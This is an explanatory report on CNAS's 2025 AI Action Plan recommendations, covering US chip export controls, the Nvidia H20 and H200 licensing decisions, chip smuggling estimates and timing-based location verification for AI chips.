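# CNAS recommendations for the 2025 US AI Action Plan: export controls and chip security

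## What did CNAS recommend for the AI Action Plan?

In March 2025, eight researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave the White House 17 recommendations for its AI Action Plan. The White House had asked the public for ideas for the plan, which it published on 23 July 2025. The researchers wanted the government to help American companies build AI faster and spread it abroad, while keeping the most advanced chips and models away from China and other rivals. The most contested parts of that programme since then have been which chips American companies may sell to China and how officials would find smuggled ones.

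### The White House's request

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and required an action plan within 180 days. Three officials were to lead the work: the president's science adviser, the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, and the national security adviser. Trump had already revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety.

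The National Science Foundation then called for comments on 6 February, in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Anyone could submit a response of up to 15 pages by 15 March. Officials suggested about twenty topics, starting with "hardware and chips" and ending with export controls.

NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, collected the responses and has posted 10,068 of them after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones. Every respondent had to let the government reuse the text without attribution, so it is hard to trace a policy back to one submission. The submissions also overlapped considerably. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, compared about a dozen prominent ones and found that most recommended a stronger export-control office. When an idea from the CNAS list appears in later policy,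 others had usually proposed it too.

### CNAS and the eight authors

CNAS, founded in 2007, describes itself as independent and bipartisan. *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025) is its response to the White House. Vivek Chilukuri directed the Technology and National Security Program, where Bill Drexel, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers also worked. Josh Wallin and Becca Wasser belonged to the Defense Program and Michael Depp to the AI Safety and Stability Project. Paul Scharre was CNAS's executive vice president. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so "CNAS recommended" is shorthand for the views of these eight people.

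CNAS accepts money from individuals, companies, foundations and governments. It publishes a list of donors each year and requires them to leave it full control over content. At least two grants concern AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a programme on the risks of advanced AI, recommended $5,149,398 over three years for CNAS's work on AI policy and governance. The Carnegie Corporation's *Center for a New American Security* (2024) records a two-year grant for a project on US-China competition in AI and quantum technology that includes unofficial talks with China and Russia on military AI. Open Philanthropy also supported a report on chips that Egan published in July 2025. None of this shows that a funder shaped the March text, but the funding may be relevant to readers of its passages on AI risk.

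### Chips, compute and export controls

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Compute is the computing power these chips supply, usually by the thousand in large data centres. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) argues at length for controlling compute. Advancing the frontier of AI takes exponentially more compute over time. Know-how is hard to contain, because engineers talk and a rival can train a cheap model on the outputs of an expensive one. Chips are easier for a government to control because they are physical goods from a narrow supply chain.

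In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to upset this reasoning with its R1 model, which roughly matched one that OpenAI had released four months earlier and needed much less compute than comparable Western models. Egan replies that this was on trend. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so a developer who reaches that level two years after the first needs about an eighth of the compute. Being first still takes enormous numbers of chips, and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the bans on chip shipments, not money. Chip controls can delay a rival from reaching a given level of ability, but their effect is limited because the compute needed to reach it keeps falling.

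Export controls forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips. BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and in 2023 BIS widened the rules to cover them. BIS added more restrictions in December 2024. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which capped exports of compute to most countries, including many friendly ones. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, after CNAS had written its recommendations.

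### The "promote and protect" argument

CNAS calls its approach "promote and protect", a phrase from its earlier paper *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage*, published on the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025. CNAS believes that the United States leads in AI but could lose that lead because China is working hard to catch up, and that it matters a great deal which country develops the most powerful systems first. The January paper cites leading researchers who think human-level AI is possible within a decade. It argues that any such breakthrough should happen in the United States, for military and economic reasons and so that the government can manage the dangers.

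The "promote" half starts with the domestic electricity supply. The January paper projects that within five years, training one leading model will draw about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. American data centres already wait a long time for grid connections and permits. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have energy, capital and quick approvals, and in March the authors warned that with enough chips such countries could leapfrog the United States. They also expect China or the European Union to set the standards that everyone else follows if Washington stays passive.

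The case for "protect" rests on how easy it is to copy a finished model. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but the result is a file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who steals the file has the model. On this view, building a larger data centre with poor security partly benefits whoever steals the models trained there. Chip controls also fall under "protect", because a country short of chips has more reason to steal models.

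Critics dispute the premise behind the chip recommendations. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that chips are made by the million and are easy to smuggle, while lost sales cut the revenue that pays for American research. The Center for Data Innovation made a similar complaint in its response to the White House, calling the controls "whack-a-mole". The evidence of leakage is strong. As late as September 2026, C4ADS (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips into China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. But leakage alone doesn't show that the controls are useless, since they may still raise a rival's costs. CNAS treats the smuggling as a reason to enforce the rules better, and the January paper had already granted that controls "cannot alone preserve America's edge".

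The argument also has some internal tension. Promoting American AI abroad means exporting chips, and each shipment adds to what BIS has to track. The March response opens with "America's AI dominance", echoing the government's request. Four months later, in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of staff comments on the finished plan, Chilukuri warned that public talk of dominance conflicts with asking allies to build on American technology, because foreign governments already fear dependence. The authors probably chose the March wording with their government reader in mind.

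### The 17 recommendations

Chilukuri and colleagues sort their proposals under five themes. In shortened form, with numbers added, they are:

- Promote America's AI Advantage: (1) fast-track secure AI infrastructure; (2) attract AI talent from around the world; (3) write a strategy for promoting US AI globally; (4) find a way to remove censorship quickly from Chinese open-source AI; (5) establish a President's Council on Artificial Intelligence.
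- Protect America's AI Edge: (6) improve export controls on leading AI chips; (7) raise security at AI labs and data centres; (8) keep assessing the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and be ready to protect highly sensitive capabilities.
- Monitor and Shape Frontier AI Development: (9) strengthen the government's capacity to understand new AI; (10) use federal expertise for an agile approach to risk that favours innovation; (11) promote research on robustness and reliability; (12) meet China regularly in the US-China AI Working Group.
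- Secure American AI-Bio Leadership: (13) improve screening at cloud laboratories and gene synthesis companies; (14) redirect biodefence investment towards adaptability and speed; (15) issue a political declaration on responsible AI in biotechnology; (16) prioritise research on technical safeguards against AI that helps non-state groups make bioweapons.
- Accelerate AI Adoption in the Military: (17) enhance and speed up the Defense Department's use of AI.

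The chip item includes quarterly reviews of the controls and a larger budget for BIS. Items 7 and 9 assign work to the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI).

In the passages on talent that Just Security quotes, CNAS recommends adding AI jobs with proven shortages to "Schedule A", a federal list of occupations for which employers can hire foreigners without the usual recruitment steps and labour certification. It also recommends speeding up visa appointments and vetting for people with job offers in advanced AI research.

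CNAS proposed "special compute zones", where federal, state and local authorities would align their permits and regulations so that companies could build infrastructure with fewer delays. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed zones of the same name, with room for clusters of at least five gigawatts.

The most unusual of CNAS's 17 proposals is for the United States to release altered copies of free Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's R1, with the hidden censorship removed. Chinese regulation requires AI to uphold "core socialist values", and CNAS thinks releasing uncensored copies would embarrass Beijing and make Chinese AI less attractive. Depp was still pressing the idea in July, when he asked the government to support companies, nonprofits and hobbyists who do this work. However, an altered R1 would still be a DeepSeek model, so its popularity would not obviously help American ones.

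The proposed President's Council on AI would follow the President's Council on Bioethics, an advisory panel that George W. Bush created in 2001.

In biosecurity, CNAS concentrates on the points where a digital design becomes a physical organism. Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, and cloud laboratories run experiments for remote customers, so both can check who is making a request and what they want. CNAS models the biotechnology declaration on an earlier American declaration on military AI. It expects China to resist joining, but thinks that principles set early can influence even countries that stay out.

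CNAS argues that the Defense Department needs to test AI systems both thoroughly and quickly, with soldiers involved from the first concept onwards so that they come to trust the systems. It also wants the armed services to work out in advance where their autonomous systems might interfere with one another.

### What changed between January and March

Much of the list was already in the January paper. In it, CNAS asked for faster permits, better security at data centres, research to make AI reliable, and a funded AISI focused on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. CNAS also proposed that foreign data centres meet security standards before receiving large shipments of chips.

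Chip controls were mostly background in the January paper and became a separate recommendation in March. The March paper also added items on talent visas, Chinese open models, the President's Council and a working group with China, as well as all of the biosecurity and military themes. Most of these additions were not new to CNAS and, according to the paper, it drew on earlier CNAS reports on military AI, biosecurity and competition with China. The item on Chinese models was clearly prompted by DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January, the same day the first paper came out.

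One demand softened between January and March. In January the paper called for explicit legal authority to keep dangerous future models from reaching adversaries, as a priority for the first 100 days. The March summary asks only that the government have "the capability" to protect highly sensitive capabilities "if they do materialize". The change may be because the White House had asked for ways to avoid burdensome requirements.

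Chilukuri co-wrote a working paper on security features built into chips, released by CNAS (2024) in December 2024. The January paper mentions these features in passing, and none of the 17 headline recommendations names them.

### The plan of July 2025

The White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" one day after the 180-day deadline. The plan is 28 pages long (Andrews, *White House unveils AI Action Plan*) and contains more than 90 federal policy actions by the administration's count (ExecutiveGov, *White House Issues AI Action Plan*). These fall under three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. The third pillar includes chip export controls, biosecurity, and the testing of powerful models for national security risks.

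The plan has little legal force of its own. It describes its contents as "policy recommendations" and lists "recommended policy actions" under each heading, many with a lead agency. These range from requirements for recipients of federal research money to topics that agencies should "explore". Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, which do bind agencies. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains that one of them gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for exporting American AI. BIS would have to act to change what Nvidia may sell to China, and Congress would have to pass a law to increase BIS's budget.

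## How did CNAS propose to restrict chips and still promote American AI abroad?

CNAS wanted China to get fewer advanced chips and most other countries to get American AI more easily. Its researchers supplied much of the detail after the March response, in comments to the government in April and December 2025 and in Egan's July report. The Trump administration actively promoted American AI abroad, but by January 2026 it was also ready to license the sale to China of chips that earlier rules had blocked.

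### A review every quarter

BIS had been rewriting its chip rules about once a year, which CNAS thought was too slow for the technology. In a passage that Just Security quotes, CNAS proposes quarterly reviews, with "the authority to make targeted adjustments to controls". BIS could then change one threshold without rewriting the whole rule.

Thresholds matter because companies design chips to fit under them. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, giving it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The October 2023 rule set its main threshold at 4,800 and a lower one at 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, giving it a TPP of 2,368.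 The rule also limits performance per square millimetre of chip, and the H20 stays under that limit too.

Nvidia's H20 has only 15% of the standard H100's rated arithmetic speed, but it reads its memory faster, at 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. Memory speed often limits how fast a trained model can answer users, because the chip has to keep reading the model's weights as it produces each word. So the H20 could still be very good at running models. That became more important with reasoning models like DeepSeek's R1, which write out long chains of working before they answer. A quarterly review could plausibly have added a memory limit during 2024.

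Such frequent reviews can make planning harder for chip companies. Designs take years, and a company that can't predict the next threshold may end up with stock it can't sell. Other respondents to the White House wanted more deliberation. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked BIS to run scenario exercises before each new control and measure the effects afterwards. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted a standing industry board to advise on new controls. BIS could already act quickly by notifying a company in writing that a particular product now needed a licence, so the CNAS proposal mainly added a regular schedule.

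### The H20 and H200 decisions

The government used that instrument in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August it agreed to license the chip in return for 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

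A larger change followed Trump's October 2025 summit with Xi Jinping. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but faster memory. Its TPP is more than three times the main 2023 limit and nearly seven times that of the H20.

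BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse a licence for such chips. Now it would judge applications case by case, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The conditions are fairly demanding:

- The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply and that the sale will not delay their orders.
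- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume that goes to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the chips may not go to military users.

In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had licences but deliveries were negligible. This was partly because Beijing had been blocking the imports. ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August, after China began to grant import licences case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Those chips were meant to go to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments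 reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* pointed out that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper family to China in its third quarter, then stopped. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company forecast no more of these sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Washington still permitted the sales, so the effective limits at that point were Chinese import policy and Nvidia's own decision.

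Slow review explains reasonably well why eighteen months passed between the October 2023 rule and the letter blocking the H20, which Nvidia sold in China for much of that time. It explains very little after April 2025. The block was reversed three months after the letter, though the chip had not changed. The purpose of the controls had shifted from keeping computing power away from China to keeping China on American products at a profit. If BIS had reviewed its rules every quarter under the same president, it would probably have reached the same result, perhaps sooner.

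### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration's diffusion framework extended the controls to the rest of the world and put countries in three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips nearly freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country was capped at roughly 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, but could get more in return for security commitments. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the cap. The framework also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

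AI companies disagreed about it in their responses to the White House. Google complained of "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. OpenAI wanted to keep the three groups but move more countries into the top one. Anthropic wanted to lower the number of chips that countries in the middle group could buy without review.

In *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (April 2025), CNAS endorsed the framework's security aims but thought it complicated and noted that it had alarmed partner countries. The five objectives were to keep the American lead in compute, stop smuggling, prevent any competitor from overtaking the United States, stop adversaries from training frontier models through the cloud, and promote American AI abroad. To keep competitors from overtaking the United States, CNAS would have kept "cap-like restrictions" on the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It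 wanted small quantities of chips to flow easily to all countries. It also warned that even a short pause in controls could set off stockpiling and smuggling.

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. But according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), most of the text remained in the regulations until November 2026, which left companies unsure which parts still applied.

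The caps on chip exports to the Gulf also ended. In the same month as the BIS announcement, Trump agreed to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, ten times the total that the framework would have allowed a capped country over three years. By July, Egan was recommending that these partnerships continue with safeguards to ensure that neither Gulf state overtakes the United States, a condition that is looser than a cap and harder to check.

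### Promoting American AI

Egan's report supplies most of the details for the proposed global strategy. The United States and its closest allies would keep the largest training facilities, while partners would get "subfrontier" compute, enough to run useful AI but not to build the most advanced models. Besides the two Gulf states, Egan names Brazil and India as large countries to build closer ties with, and Australia and the United Kingdom as allies that could host frontier data centres. She also wants the US government to support practical applications of AI, so that fewer governments feel they need their own frontier compute.

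To ease foreign governments' fear of dependence, Egan proposes technical methods that keep a customer's data private. These should help with the fear of spying, but not with the fear that the United States could cut off the service. Foreign governments have some reason for that second fear, because the United States capped chip exports in January 2025 and dropped the caps in May.

The administration's own version, the American AI Exports Program, stems from Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed alongside the Action Plan. The Commerce Department launched the program on 21 October 2025, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Groups of companies assemble "full-stack" packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government promotes the ones it selects.

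CNAS gave advice on the design in *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (December 2025). Its nine recommendations include letting companies take part without offering every layer, admitting some treaty allies, and using standards that don't lock customers in to one vendor. CNAS would concentrate money and staff on "swing markets", countries that matter strategically but where private companies may invest too little. It also recommends spending public money on exports that the market would not deliver on its own.

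Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion in the programme in March, before applications opened in April. Companies submitted 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected, and officials warned that they lacked the staff for the expanding work, as IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

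In November the Commerce Department selected the first 33 groups. By then the programme was called the American SI Exports Program, after the administration's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence". Selected groups get diplomatic help, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). From 30 November companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack, which is close to what CNAS had recommended.

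Selected companies only get help finding buyers, so selection is little evidence yet that the programme produces exports that would not have happened otherwise. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) worried in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme would simply approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Salesforce, one of the selected companies, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it doesn't look like the kind of exporter CNAS wanted scarce public money to support.

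The largest chip deals come from direct talks between governments. In November the U.S. Department of Commerce announced another such deal, with Qatar, for tens of billions of dollars of advanced chips (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

### Renting chips through the cloud

Chinese companies can rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore and train models on them over the internet. CNAS raised this in April 2025 and recommended keeping the framework's protections for model weights, which it believed also limited remote access. If the administration dropped those protections, CNAS recommended requiring data centres to check who their largest customers are as a condition of their chip licences.

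The administration acted nineteen months later, with a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s or H200s, and linked data centres count together. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though it exempts qualifying American companies there. Brazil is one of the two large countries that Egan had wanted to draw closer.

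Morrison Foerster notes that the same rule formally removes the control on model weights, which CNAS had wanted to keep. CNAS did get the outcome it wanted on remote access, though by a different method.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule rather than BIS, according to BIS's own announcement. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said this was unheard of. The gap had been public knowledge for well over a year before the rule.

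Egan has argued that the United States should rent chips to China rather than sell them. A cloud provider can watch for misuse and cut a customer off, while a chip in a Chinese data centre keeps working for years whatever the US government decides. American companies would also still earn money from Chinese demand. But a renter who trains a model keeps the weights even after losing access. Renting therefore suits everyday use of AI better than frontier training, and it depends on providers knowing who their customers really are. The November rule allows renting to small customers, who fall below its threshold, and larger ones can apply, so much will depend on how BIS treats their applications.

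### Do the controls work?

The Center for Data Innovation based its "whack-a-mole" complaint on Chinese stockpiles, chips built for running models, and growing Chinese production, which it thought kept the controls from slowing China much. It would still keep targeted controls as "hurdles" and extend them to components and packaging materials, but it put American companies' market share first.

Huang makes a related argument about dependence, that restrictions give Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, a protected home market, while licensed sales preserve American influence. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them. Both men have commercial interests in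 the matter, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

In its December 2025 comments, CNAS replied to the dependence argument. It wrote that China was still short of chips and that its leading models still trailed American ones. Chinese factories could make only a limited number of AI chips, and domestic demand left few to export. CNAS argued that large sales of H200s to China would strengthen Chinese AI and free Huawei to sell its chips abroad, where they would compete with American ones.

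The disagreement depends largely on what limits Huawei's output. If Huawei could make many more chips but lacks customers, then Nvidia's sales take business from it and slow it down, as Huang says. If its factories limit its output, Huawei sells everything it makes with or without competition from Nvidia, and Nvidia's chips add to China's total. CNAS has the stronger argument for 2025, given how hard Chinese companies worked to get chips through smugglers and foreign data centres. But its comments also contain some evidence for the other side, since Alibaba and Huawei were already marketing "AI in a box" packages abroad and Chinese open models were outperforming American ones in many languages.

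Events in 2026 further weakened the dependence argument. Washington offered China a much better chip than the H20, and Beijing blocked it for months, then let in a limited number. A government that rations imports to build its own industry is unlikely to let itself become dependent. Huang could fairly answer that the controls drove Beijing to do this. They probably hastened the effort, but China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls.

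The cost to American companies is easier to estimate. Nvidia's licensed sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter are substantial, though small compared with the $57 billion of total revenue it reported for the same quarter a year earlier. The figure understates what China might buy if neither government restricted the trade. But Nvidia loses revenue from a blocked sale only if no one else buys the chip. In 2026, CNAS researchers James Sanders, Egan and Rory Madigan found that chip production itself had become a binding constraint on the AI build-out. While that shortage lasts, most of the chips that Nvidia can't sell to China will go to other buyers.

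## How would smuggled chips be found, and can location verification help?

In March 2025, CNAS mainly wanted more money and people to fight smuggling. In a passage that Just Security quotes, it asked Congress to "significantly increase" the BIS budget, partly to hire "additional technical specialists and field investigators". The passage gives no figure, but another respondent, the Center for AI Policy, suggested an extra $75 million a year and a one-off $100 million for computer systems.

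Most of the later debate has been about location verification, a technical check that a chip is in or near the place where its owner says it is. The summary of the submission by Chilukuri and colleagues does not mention it, and neither do the passages in Just Security. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a CNAS working paper, recommended it three months after the submission. Neither Grunewald nor Fist was among the submission's eight authors. Erich Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that had been promoting location verification since 2024.

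### The enforcement office

BIS had a budget of $191 million in mid-2025. It had spent about $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, and according to Grunewald and Fist that amount had been shrinking in real terms for seven years. Six export control officers covered East, South and Southeast Asia, and only one of them handled Southeast Asia, where many smuggling routes begin, along with Australasia. BIS reportedly had two Mandarin speakers in May 2024. Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit what it can investigate inside China.

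The White House asked Congress for $313 million for fiscal year 2026, a 64% increase. Grunewald and Fist supported the request and argued that it would pay for itself if BIS collected penalties on about 2,100 smuggled H100s a year. That seems optimistic. Their precedent is the $300 million penalty BIS imposed in 2023 on Seagate, an established American company. A Malaysian shell company that disappears after one shipment will pay nothing, so most of the money would have to come from the server makers and distributors that sold to it. BIS can fine such companies without proving that they knew about a violation, but it has reportedly been reluctant to do so.

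A larger budget would not necessarily put more investigators on chips. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had spent recent budget increases mainly on controls against Russia and on a new office for the security of communications technology. It also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last done a bureau-wide staffing plan in 2016.

Chip companies are better placed to notice smuggling, but the law gives them little reason to look hard for it. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and Nvidia's chips often pass through a server maker and several resellers before reaching a user.

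### How many chips are smuggled?

Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 AI chips, worth several billion dollars, were smuggled into China in 2024. They estimated that these chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

The result comes from many simulations of two smuggling routes, with the uncertain inputs drawn at random each time. On the first route, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers. On the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy in bulk and send some of the chips to China.

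The first route relies heavily on guesswork. Grunewald and Fist assumed between 38 and 150 sellers in China, based on press reports and their search of three Chinese websites, where they found 132 listings for banned chips. They assumed the average seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. At those rates, 75 sellers would sell between about 15,000 and 900,000 chips a year. Some listings were probably fake, and one seller may run several shops, but the largest dealers may not advertise at all.

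The authors acknowledge this uncertainty, but they sometimes claim more than their model supports. They write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, while the 90% range of their estimate runs from about 20,000 to 800,000. They also treat Nvidia's large sales to Singapore as a sign of diversion, which is a weak argument because Nvidia counts those sales by billing address and says it ships nearly all of the goods elsewhere.

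Better evidence has since come from court cases. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's AI compute. This figure combines an estimate based on chips that went missing outside China with one based on sales inside it. The sales estimate uses CNAS's assumptions about sellers, so the Epoch AI and CNAS studies are not independent.

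Epoch AI also added up the known allegations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of them. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Neither case had been proven when Epoch AI published its estimate. If the allegations are broadly right, a few very large buyers account for far more smuggling than the market stalls in Shenzhen, although investigators are also most likely to notice large schemes.

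### What the working paper proposed

Grunewald and Fist made six recommendations. Besides the larger BIS budget and location verification, they wanted:

- chip companies to check their buyers more thoroughly, require the same of their distributors, and tell BIS what they were doing
- anyone who moves or sells more than 100 controlled chips abroad to notify BIS within a month
- intelligence agencies to map smuggling networks and share leads with BIS
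- Congress to reward whistleblowers and let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf, for a share of the penalty

The notification rule would probably make the other measures more useful, because BIS can't tell that a chip is missing unless it knows who is supposed to have it. CNAS thought BIS could create the rule under its existing powers. The whistleblower reward would be 10% to 30% of the penalty, as it is for tips to the US securities regulator. A reward suits this trade because brokers and sales staff often know where the chips are going.

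Inspections are easier to fool. In one case the paper describes, a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped set up a shell company with its own website and rented space in a data centre, so that Nvidia's inspectors would find the chips installed. The chips went to China some weeks later.

US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to Techzine's *US authorities trace AI servers with hidden trackers*. These trackers can produce good evidence, but only against people investigators already suspect.

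### How a location check works

GPS is a poor fit for this job. Its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake. The main alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
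3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to reach the chip and come back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km between the server and the chip. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 3 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A cautious operator might allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond. The limit would then be 450 km, and a reply from Shenzhen would still take more than 17 milliseconds.

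The true distance is usually much shorter than the maximum, because cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to compute its signature. This makes the method imprecise, but it only has to show that a chip isn't in China. Some places need a nearby landmark server. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server in under 2 milliseconds.

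A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far from the server, because network congestion, an indirect cable route or a busy machine can all add delay. A chip in Singapore may take 30 milliseconds to answer, long enough that it could be in Shenzhen. A quick reply does prove that the chip is nearby, since the signal can't travel faster than light. If the chip doesn't reply at all, it may be in China, switched off, broken or on a network with no outside connection.

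The check also fails if someone gets the key out of the chip. A smuggler could then have an ordinary computer in Singapore sign the replies while the real chip runs in Shenzhen. Without the key, the computer would have to forward the messages to Shenzhen, and the journey would add the 26 milliseconds. So the scheme's security depends on how hard it is to extract a key from a chip that the smuggler owns and can take apart.

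Grunewald and Fist propose a version in which the owner decides when to run the check and the chip designer learns only roughly where the chip is. BIS could press owners to take part by making regular proof of location a condition for importing chips.

### Cost and value

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the first full report on the idea, found that a software-only version was feasible and relatively cheap. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS researchers thought the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. They expected the system to need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the price in the Malaysian case, that would buy 50 to 250 smuggled H100s.

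Those sums don't include the cost of paying people to follow up failed checks. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), takes a broader view and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared several methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They prefer timed replies, with physical inspections when a check raises suspicion. They judge this more robust than video inspections or inventory software, and cheaper in the long run than inspecting everything in person.

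CSET expects the system to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks its shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require one. It also says a single body should keep track of where each chip belongs, even after several resales, and a third party certified by BIS should run the servers. Otherwise, a shell company might be responsible for reporting on itself.

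The value of the leads depends on the budget CNAS asked for in March. If a million exported chips reported every month and 1% failed the check for innocent reasons, BIS would get 10,000 false alarms a month. Many would come from the same buildings, but six officers still could not work through them all. The check is most useful against large frauds like the ones prosecutors allege, where thousands of chips from one buyer stop responding at once.

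Location verification would do little about chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install the update that enables it. A failed check doesn't turn a chip off, but BIS can use it to decide whom to investigate and which buyer should get no more chips.

### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar objection about scale, since chips sit inside servers that may belong to several layers of companies. This makes it hard to work out who is responsible for a chip, but it matters less for the timing check, in which the chip itself signs the reply.

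Supporters reply that the main parts already exist. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that advanced chips can already prove their identity to a remote computer, and that developers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s. Calling the system "untested" is therefore too strong, but a demonstration with willing participants is weak evidence of how it would hold up against smugglers with money and time.

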